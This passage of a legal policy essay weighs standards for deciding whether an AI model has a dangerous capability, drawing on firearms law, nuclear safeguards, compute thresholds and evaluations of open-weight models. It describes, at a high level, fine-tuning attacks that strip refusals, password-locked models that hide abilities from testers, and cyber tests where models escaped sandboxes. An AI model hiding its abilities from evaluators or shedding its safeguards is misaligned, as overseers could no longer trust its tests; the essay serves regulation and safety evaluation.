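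The Justice Department offered two other remedies in 2022. It excluded raw materials, such as an unformed block of metal, that are not clearly identifiable as unfinished gun parts. AI has no obvious equivalent, since almost any language model could be the starting point for fine-tuning. The Department also noted that ATF will classify a product on request. Critics complained that these classifications were neither binding nor public.

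An AI regulator could do better by issuing binding decisions before a model's release and publishing the reasons, without the dangerous details. Because elicitation methods improve quickly, a decision on a model should expire sooner than one on a gun, which can stand for as long as the design and the available tools stay much the same.

### What the owner must know

A gun can be a machine gun without its owner being guilty of a crime. In *Smith*, the Eighth Circuit required only that the defendant know he had a firearm. The court had little doubt that he did, since he had hidden the gun under a shed and asked $300 for it.

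In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew of the characteristics that made the weapon a machine gun. Halbrook, as quoted by Knighton, thinks this partly makes up for the vagueness of "readily", because a person who does not know what the gun can do should not be convicted.

Under a similar rule, Model A's developer would have a good defence to a criminal charge, because it has recorded only 30% and nobody has told it that the model could reach 55%. The defence would fail if its engineers had already obtained 55% in an unreported test. A mistaken belief that the statute didn't cover such a model would not help the developer, because the rule requires knowledge of the model's characteristics, not of the law.

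Civil forfeiture is different, as Alverson's case shows. The seller had assured him in writing that nobody could convert his rifle without damaging it or making the receiver useless. Griffin gave this letter weight, but the majority held that it did not create a real factual dispute, and Alverson lost the rifle.

A regulator could similarly restrict Model A because of what it can do, without alleging that the developer knew about the capability. That would be fairer than a criminal conviction, but it could cost the developer far more than Alverson lost. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a much stronger claim than the owner of one rifle to a clear rule and a decision before release.

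## Capability that could be brought out by any means at all

Courts applying the word "readily" had to decide how much work was too much. Under the merely possible standard they would not have to, because any amount of work counts. They would still need to know which kinds of work count, and "any means" has at least three readings:

- **Input reading:** some prompt brings out the capability, while the model's parameters stay fixed and the user adds no software.
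- **Scaffold reading:** the parameters stay fixed, but the user may build any software around the model.
- **Training reading:** the user may also train the model further, without limit.

### The collapse argument

Critics can argue that the standard is unworkable on all three readings, and that in practice it collapses into a rule about how large a model is:

1. With unlimited further training, nearly any large model can acquire the capability.
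2. With an unlimited scaffold, the added software may do the work, so nearly any model qualifies.
3. With prompts alone, there are too many possibilities to test, so nobody can show by testing that the capability is absent.
4. A tribunal still has to separate lawful models from unlawful ones. It must therefore fall back on something it can measure, usually the model's size or its training compute.

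In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, or to help develop a system that would. But the international regime he describes prohibits training runs above a compute threshold and doesn't test what anyone could do with the resulting model.

His main reason, ahead of untestability, is that he wants to stop such models before they exist, because a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a few. Under any of the three standards, a rule that applies before training has to use something like compute, because there is no model to test yet.

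### Unlimited training, and the reply that a cap would help

The claim about training is true but rather trivial. Someone with enough money could take a harmless model and overwrite its parameters with those of a dangerous model of the same design. The harmless model has the capability only in the sense that its parameters could be replaced in this way. The claim also has exceptions, such as a model too small to learn the task, or a task for which nobody has suitable training data or a way to recognise success.

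The obvious fix is a cap on added training. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have become a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below those figures, it would have been a "derivative" of the original, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI.

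The bill used this cap to decide which models it covered, but a legislature could also use it to define capability, so that a model counts as having any ability that further training below the cap could give it. SB 1047's figure would be high for that purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, the main first stage of training. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to pre-train, 1% is 10²⁴, and the cap was 30 times that.

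A spending cap does stop the standard from covering everything, but the standard then depends on what an actor with a particular budget, such as $10 million, could elicit. With a cap of $100,000, Model B would lack the capability at release, as it does under the reasonably elicitable standard with that budget. The legislature would also have to specify the actor's skill and time.

In theory, a capped standard with no reference date still differs from the reasonably elicitable standard, because it would also count cheap methods that nobody has found. The cheap method for Model B would have worked on the day of release, so Model B would have had the capability all along. But a tribunal sitting on that day could not have known this. It would have had to judge by the methods it knew about, perhaps with some allowance for discoveries, which is a form of the reasonably elicitable standard.

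### Software that does the work

A scaffold could contain a finished attack program that the tested model only has to start. This part of the collapse argument is easier to answer, because an evaluator can run the same scaffold with a weak, freely available model. If the score hardly changes, it was due to the scaffold rather than the tested model.

The comparison is less helpful when the model and the scaffold both contribute to the result. Suppose the tested model scores 30% alone, the scaffold scores 25% with the weak model, and the tested model and scaffold together score 60%. The tested model clearly contributes something, but an engineer with unlimited time could keep moving work into the scaffold until almost any model was good enough. The law would need to limit how much engineering counts, and setting that limit would again mean describing an actor.

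### Why nobody can test every prompt

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A tester running a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

Random sampling can't show that no prompt will bring out the capability. If a tester draws n prompts at random and none brings it out, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all prompts would. After a million failed prompts, that limit is three in a million, so up to 3 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁴ prompts could still work, and an attacker needs only one.

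Engineers can know what a bridge will hold without testing every load, because a bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Prompts have no such order, so a model's result on one prompt does not settle its result on another. In the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built, adding a single string to the prompt changed performance from weak to strong, and similar strings did not necessarily work at all.

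The best reply to this step comes from the same experiment, in which fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden ability without the password. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model thoroughly and still finds no dangerous ability has decent evidence that no prompt would bring it out. But fine-tuning fell short on one task, so this evidence is not proof, and a law that required proof of absence would still be impossible to satisfy.

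The input reading is also broader than it looks, because a prompt can contain the answer. A model that copies an attack program from its instructions has demonstrated very little capability. A tribunal would have to disregard prompts that reveal too much of the answer, and deciding which prompts do so requires the same kind of judgment as applying the word "readily".

The difficulties exist on every reading, but the last step of the argument is too strong, because a tribunal need not fall back on size or compute. Executive Order 14110 used a compute figure as an interim test for its broad definition, but a regulator could instead rely on fine-tuning tests or treat its own uncertainty as a reason to act.

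### "Cannot rule out" decisions

Some developers already do the latter. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it "could not rule out the need" for them, though it had not determined that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them concerned whether a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better on some proxy tasks than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some outside testers found that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

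Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the accompanying announcement, explains that under the company's policy the higher level applies to any model the company has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It adds that the company may remove the safeguards if further testing shows that the model has not crossed the threshold.

A "cannot rule out" rule is best understood as placing the burden of proof on the developer, and it works with any of the three standards. Under the merely possible standard, "could" refers to what some method would do to the model, whereas in Anthropic's decision it refers to what the company knew. Some method would bring out the capability in almost every large model, but a company with good enough evidence can still rule a threshold out. Anthropic had done that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Opus 4 it ruled out the need for the next level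 of safeguards up.

OpenAI used the same words about Astra on 7 August 2026, before the model's release. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI added monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

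By 18 August, OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet it, "with the right tools and access". In expert-led tests, Astra had escaped a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

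The finding came 25 days after the suspicion. A rule based on the demonstrated standard would have required nothing of OpenAI during that time, although staff were already working with the model. But Astra is only one case, and it doesn't show how often such suspicions are wrong.

These decisions led to safeguards and delay, which a company can reverse. The same rule would be much harsher if it triggered a permanent ban. It also leaves the company to judge what it can't rule out, so a less careful rival with identical results might announce that it had ruled out reaching the threshold. A statute would have to specify how much evidence is enough and, for misuse, whose efforts the testers must match.

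The evidence may also get harder to produce. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That commitment replaces a hard question about a threshold with an easier comparison between two models. This is the kind of fallback expected under the collapse argument, except that it measures models against an earlier model's ability rather than by compute.

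### A possibility test measured in kilograms

Nuclear inspectors have used a possibility test for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity". *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) quotes the agency's definition of this as the approximate amount for which the "possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before use in a weapon.

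An inspector can apply these figures without knowing whether a state has competent bomb designers, but the figures still contain assumptions about the actor. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it assumes a different adversary. Moore also notes that a significant quantity is more than the minimum needed for a bomb, contrary to common belief. It includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, so a state that wastes less could manage with less.

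The IAEA's advisers proposed the figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection*. The uranium figures in the agency's first glossary, from 1980, are still in use. Moore explains that the figures are hard to change because halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money.

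An out-of-date figure does limited damage in the nuclear case, because the physics stays the same and nobody can make a bomb without the material. But AI developers learn to do more with less compute every year. The training compute is also needed only once, since anyone with a copy of the trained model can run it without repeating the training.

The IAEA's example is more useful as a guide to how to use such a number. Inspectors use the 8 kg figure for plutonium to decide how closely to watch a state, and a state does not break a rule just by holding that much.

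### What training compute measures, and what it misses

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the main case for using compute this way. Every developer of an advanced model needs a lot of compute, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold would not burden universities and small companies. A model's average prediction error also falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, but practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped.

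*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the AI developer Cohere, objects that better data and later optimisation can matter more than compute. It points out that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. But it does count against using size as the proxy for capability.

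Developers can also stay below a compute threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do so, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and allowing more computing time when the model runs. It finds that none of the threshold regimes it reviews imposes duties based on computing time used when the model runs. Those regimes therefore don't account for the large gains that AISI found in its hacking tests from a bigger token budget alone.

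The amount of compute used to train a model is open to dispute, because estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

If Models A and B each took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover neither model and a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover both. Publishing the new method for Model B would change neither result. The developer therefore knows in advance whether the rule applies, but the regulator can't tell from the threshold which model an attacker could use.

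### How fast the proxy drifts

Suppose developers need 10²⁶ operations today to train a model with some dangerous ability, and their methods become g times more efficient each year. After t years they need 10²⁶/gᵗ operations. If g is 3, they need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ misses every model with that ability that a developer trains using only that much compute.

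Nobody knows g precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a several-fold gain per year, possibly tenfold or more, counting better data as well as better algorithms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then used families of Meta's Llama models, each built to a single recipe, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate of this drift is a factor of 6, with a range from 1 (no drift) to 50. The estimate depends heavily on the model family, with Llama 2 alone giving about 4 and Llama 3.1 alone about 20. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure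 but found no strong reason to exclude it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. Its estimate of 60× a year depends on subjective weights for the different levels. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a much smaller gain, about 1.6× a year, when the data and model size stay fixed.

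| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*) | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| 3 times (the example above) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

These estimates partly measure different things. A regulator cares about every way of reaching the dangerous ability with less compute, including better data, so the 1.6 figure is probably too low for legal purposes.

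The drift may not be steady either, so a threshold could work well for years and then fail soon after one invention. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to a single design change, from older networks to the transformer. It also finds that gains depend on scale. Over ten years they might come to only 20-fold for very small training runs, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold.

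Barnett considers it necessary to lower the threshold as methods improve. If the lower threshold applied to every model, it would also cover old, inefficient models that had become no more dangerous. The law could avoid this by applying the threshold for the year the developer trained the model. Barnett warns that the approach would stop working if a single consumer graphics processor became enough to train a dangerous model.

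An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording would have kept pace with progress automatically, but it would have required the capability tests that a compute threshold is supposed to avoid. Legislators later replaced it with a minimum training cost of $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, models above the compute threshold fall below that minimum, and the law no longer covers them.

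### Compute as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and having a way to update it. Compute would then determine which models need thorough testing, and a test based on a reference actor would determine which of those have the capability. Developers could no longer defend a dangerous model by pointing to its small training run, unless the model fell below the threshold.

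The threshold should sit well below the level at which regulators expect danger, because missing a dangerous model that nobody may look at again is worse than putting a harmless one through a round of testing. If regulators review the threshold every two years and efficiency improves threefold a year, it has to start at least nine times lower to stay adequate until the next review. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the margin is 36-fold. At MIRI's rate it is 3,600-fold, which would bring in many of the small developers that the threshold was supposed to spare. Reviewing it every six months would cut that last margin to about eightfold, so frequent review matters more than choosing the exact starting figure.

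As a further safeguard, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do so only after it learns of the model, and by then the developer may no longer control every copy.

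## Models whose weights anyone can download

A regulator that finds a dangerous capability in a model running only on its developer's servers can order the developer to restrict access. Such an order achieves much less for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, or weights. This is the main reason to judge open-weight models by what any downloader could get them to do.

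### What release changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. Users download it from the website Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but it could not recall those copies, see what downloaders do with them or close the downloaders' accounts. Downloaders can also switch off any filter that came with the model.

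People who download a model can also remove its refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra training meant to resist it. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one such attack raised its score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence of what a downloadable model will do for a determined user. But Hossain and colleagues measured mainly whether models would comply, and a model that complies may still be unable to help.

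Elicitation methods also keep improving while the weights stay available. If Model B is open-weight, anyone who downloaded it can use the cheap method published after 14 months.

### The chance that somebody succeeds

The formula for repeated attempts at a task also applies to many people trying separately. If N people independently try to bring out a prohibited capability and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1 in 10,000 and N is 50,000, the chance is about 99%, even though almost everyone fails.

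Fifty thousand is less than 2% of the monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, though one person can download a model many times and few downloaders want to misuse it. N should still include some people with good intentions, because a researcher who elicits a capability and publishes the altered weights makes that capability available to everyone else.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed:

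| Assumption | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50,000 independent actors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance | 99% |
| 50,000 actors, with a 90% chance that the model can't do the task for any of them and a 10% chance that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance | 10% |
| 5,000 independent actors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance | 39% |
| 5,000 actors whose shared tips raise each one's chance to 1 in 2,000 | 92% |
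| 49,990 actors with a 1 in a million chance, and ten with a 30% chance | 97% |

Failures are correlated because everyone is working on the same weights. If the model lacks some essential ability, all 50,000 people fail. In the second row, the average chance per person is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that anyone succeeds is only 10%. Anyone who quotes the 99% figure has to explain why the attempts would fail for unrelated reasons.

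Shared methods raise the figure, as the fourth row shows, and also make each success more harmful. With 50,000 independent actors, the expected number of successes is five, but if one successful actor publishes a working version, thousands of people may have the capability within days.

In the last row, the 49,990 ordinary actors together have only a 5% chance of producing a success. The ten well-equipped actors account for nearly all the risk, even though the average chance per person is lower than in the first row. A legislature that based its standard on the average downloader would overlook those ten.

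Testing what the best-equipped downloader could do is also more practical than testing for all downloaders together. To keep the chance that any of 50,000 independent actors succeeds below 10%, each actor's chance of success would have to be below about 1 in 475,000. To show that with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 1.4 million attempts without a single success. Hiring one strong team and seeing how far it gets is a much smaller job. This test could still miss an amateur's lucky idea, but so could almost any other. The team need not match an organisation that could train an equivalent model itself, because such an organisation would gain little from the download.

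### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used much the same reasoning before it released gpt-oss-120b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this party has machine-learning expertise, can collect relevant data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot train such a model from scratch.

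The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, simulated an attacker using the company's training systems. They trained one version of the model to almost never refuse unsafe requests while preserving its general abilities. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They then compared these with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

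In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Much of the gain from fine-tuning came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser.

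Fine-tuning the model for hacking achieved very little. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released it.

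This test is much more demanding than those most developers report. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests run before release. The test would have detected the capability in both invented models, since $1 million well spent on elicitation brings even Model B to about 58%.

Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models. But they may have understated what an attacker would achieve, because they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, and did not try putting back the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

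The conclusion also relies on o3 being safely below a threshold that OpenAI has not published. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release under a nondisclosure agreement. It noted that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the conclusion depended heavily on the fourth, the protocol test. METR asked for clear criteria for "High", but OpenAI said only that it had internal thresholds. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR considered all six urgent ones at least partly addressed.

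METR adds that the threat model left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A malicious downloader with little money could use the start-up's work. For a downloadable model, the reference actor's resources should therefore include whatever other people are likely to give away.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

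Since downloaders can easily remove refusals, some researchers have tried to stop models from learning dangerous material at all. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and no worse on unrelated subjects. The effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

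The protection had a large gap, because the filtered models could use the answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it. Adding a second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic, closed this gap. But every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They note that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

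The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $150 at the rate Wei and colleagues paid for computing in their hacking experiment. The fine-tuning experiment therefore shows that filtering withstands a cheap attack, but not what a team with $100,000 could do. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. The inventors of some defences claimed resistance to thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues report that the best of these defences last only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them.

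Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, became more effective as models grew, and withstood adversarial fine-tuning. But the researchers tested no models beyond 7 billion parameters, and warn that much larger ones might learn from the few dangerous examples that the filter misses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its internal representations predicted how dangerous a virus was about as well as those of a model trained without filtering, even before any fine-tuning.

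OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving several biological datasets, with no visible effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. Hacking knowledge may be especially difficult to filter out because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

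A legal standard should reward a developer whose filtering works. Suppose filtering raised the cost of bringing Model A's score up to 50%, from $46,000 to $2 million. Under the reasonably elicitable standard, with an actor who can spend $100,000, the model would no longer have the capability. The developer would get no credit for this under the merely possible standard. Under the demonstrated standard, the developer had no need to filter, because the model's recorded score was 30%.

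### Government tests of open-weight models in 2026

AISI compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts overcame these refusals.

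The lag depends on what the tests cover. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the same DeepSeek model was about eight months behind on nine tests in five fields, according to Digital Today.

AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their results four days before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes these figures:

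| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Score on building attacks from known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chooses, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who could retry freely would have a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 runs. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so retrying against a real company would be harder.

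For a legal decision about release, both evaluations are closer to the developers' tests of Models A and B than to OpenAI's study. AISI did no special elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models as a result. Its narrower hacking tasks also used the restrictive 2.5-million-token limit. A regulator couldn't learn from either evaluation what Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 could do after a year of fine-tuning by people who download them.

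### When a modifier becomes responsible

If a stranger's fine-tuning takes a model over the threshold, the legal question is who is responsible for the result. The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider" but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the Commission's answer, which does not bind courts.

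Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models). The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

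The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That implies that the provider should account for smaller modifications in its risk assessment. Anyone who makes such a large modification to a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to such models. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

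If Model A took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the criterion is about 1.7 × 10²⁵. If a processor costs $4.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $5 million buys about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the criterion. Someone who took Model A over the threshold for $46,000 would use far less training compute than the criterion, and someone who only built a scaffold would use none.

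The compute figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue in a particular case that a small modification changed the model significantly. Other laws, including liability and criminal law, also apply. But one third of the original compute is a poor dividing line for misuse, because a dangerous change can take far less. A capability law could instead hold the developer responsible for what the reference actor could elicit, and hold anyone who knowingly publishes a version above its capability threshold responsible for that version, however little compute the change took.

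### What attackers already have

The argument so far has ignored what attackers could do without the release. If an equally capable model is already available, banning the new one prevents very little harm. Wallace and colleagues gave comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, and found that on most biology tests some open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

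The many-actors calculation supports the objection. Suppose an existing model already gives each of 50,000 independent actors a 9 in 100,000 chance of success, and a new model raises it to 10 in 100,000. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 98.9% to 99.3%, so the release adds less than half a percentage point. If the existing model gave each actor only a 1 in a million chance, the release would add 94 percentage points.

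Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each release is compared only with the previous one, a series of small steps can take open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release looking important. If every developer may exceed the best existing open-weight model by three points, and that model scores 30%, the seventh release can score above 50%. A legislature could avoid this by requiring comparison with the models available on a fixed date. It should also require evaluators to elicit the older models' capabilities as thoroughly as the new model's, and not to treat a closed model with working safeguards as equivalent to one that anyone can alter.

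Open release also has benefits. AISI lists private hosting, low cost and a stable base that the provider can't change or withdraw, and its own staff use open weights for some safety research. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, and that wide access spreads power more evenly. Defenders can use a hacking model to find flaws in their own systems. These are good reasons to permit a release despite a dangerous capability, but they don't affect whether the model has it. Legislators should weigh them when setting the legal consequences of crossing the threshold.

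Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from certain documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Judging a model by its most capable downloader need not make every open release presumptively unlawful, though critics may also fear that it would. It would do so if the law counted the removal of refusals as a dangerous capability, because this removal succeeded on all 21 models in *TamperBench*. But a model without useful knowledge of weapons is still harmless when it stops refusing. OpenAI's study is evidence against the critics, since gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's threshold even against an attacker with millions of dollars. The burden of proof is a more serious problem for small developers, who could not afford such a study. A regulator could exempt models much less capable than those already tested, or pay for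 the testing.

### Whether "any downloader" is a separate standard

Taken literally, "any downloader" includes hostile states and people with methods that nobody will invent for decades. This reading is equivalent to the merely possible standard and has the same problem with unlimited further training. If the phrase instead means the best-equipped downloader who would gain significantly from the model, the test is the reasonably elicitable standard with a demanding reference actor and a later reference date.

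Either change is enough to cover Model B, which lacks the capability if it is judged at release and the actor is assumed to have $100,000. With another model, even a rich actor might be unable to obtain the capability at release, but a poor one might be able to two years later.

A standard that covers future elicitation methods is harder to apply than one that assumes a bigger budget, because an evaluator can spend $5 million before release but cannot test with methods that don't exist yet. The developer would have to leave a margin for those methods, based on how quickly elicitation of similar models has improved, and the law would have to say how many years the margin must cover. For a closed model, the margin only has to last until the next test. An open-weight model has no such endpoint, so a legislature might require the margin to last until it expects better models to have made this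 one irrelevant to attackers.

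## What AI laws and company frameworks say about testing effort

Most AI laws use compute to determine which models they cover, and let developers decide how hard to test them. The most detailed wording on elicitation is in a voluntary EU code and companies' own policies. To apply these texts to Models A and B, we also assume that each model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that both developers finished training in 2026, and that both keep the weights on their own servers unless stated otherwise.

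### Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

President Biden's revoked order defined the models it covered in two ways. The broader definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes in full, applied to a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. "Exhibits" is close to the demonstrated standard, and "could be easily modified" is a version of the reasonably elicitable standard that doesn't specify who must be able to make the modification. One of the order's examples was a model that makes it substantially easier for "non-experts" to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, but "non-experts" describes the people who use the model, and an expert could have modified it for them beforehand.

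The definition covered a model even if its developer included safeguards meant to block dangerous uses, so training the model to refuse would not have exempted it. But a model also needed at least tens of billions of parameters, so one with 7 billion was not covered, however dangerous it was.

Applying the word "easily" to Model A raises the same difficulty as "readily" does in firearms law, because crossing the threshold is cheap but takes experienced engineers more than two weeks. Once the $10,000 method is public, there is a stronger case for calling Model B easily modified than there is for Model A.

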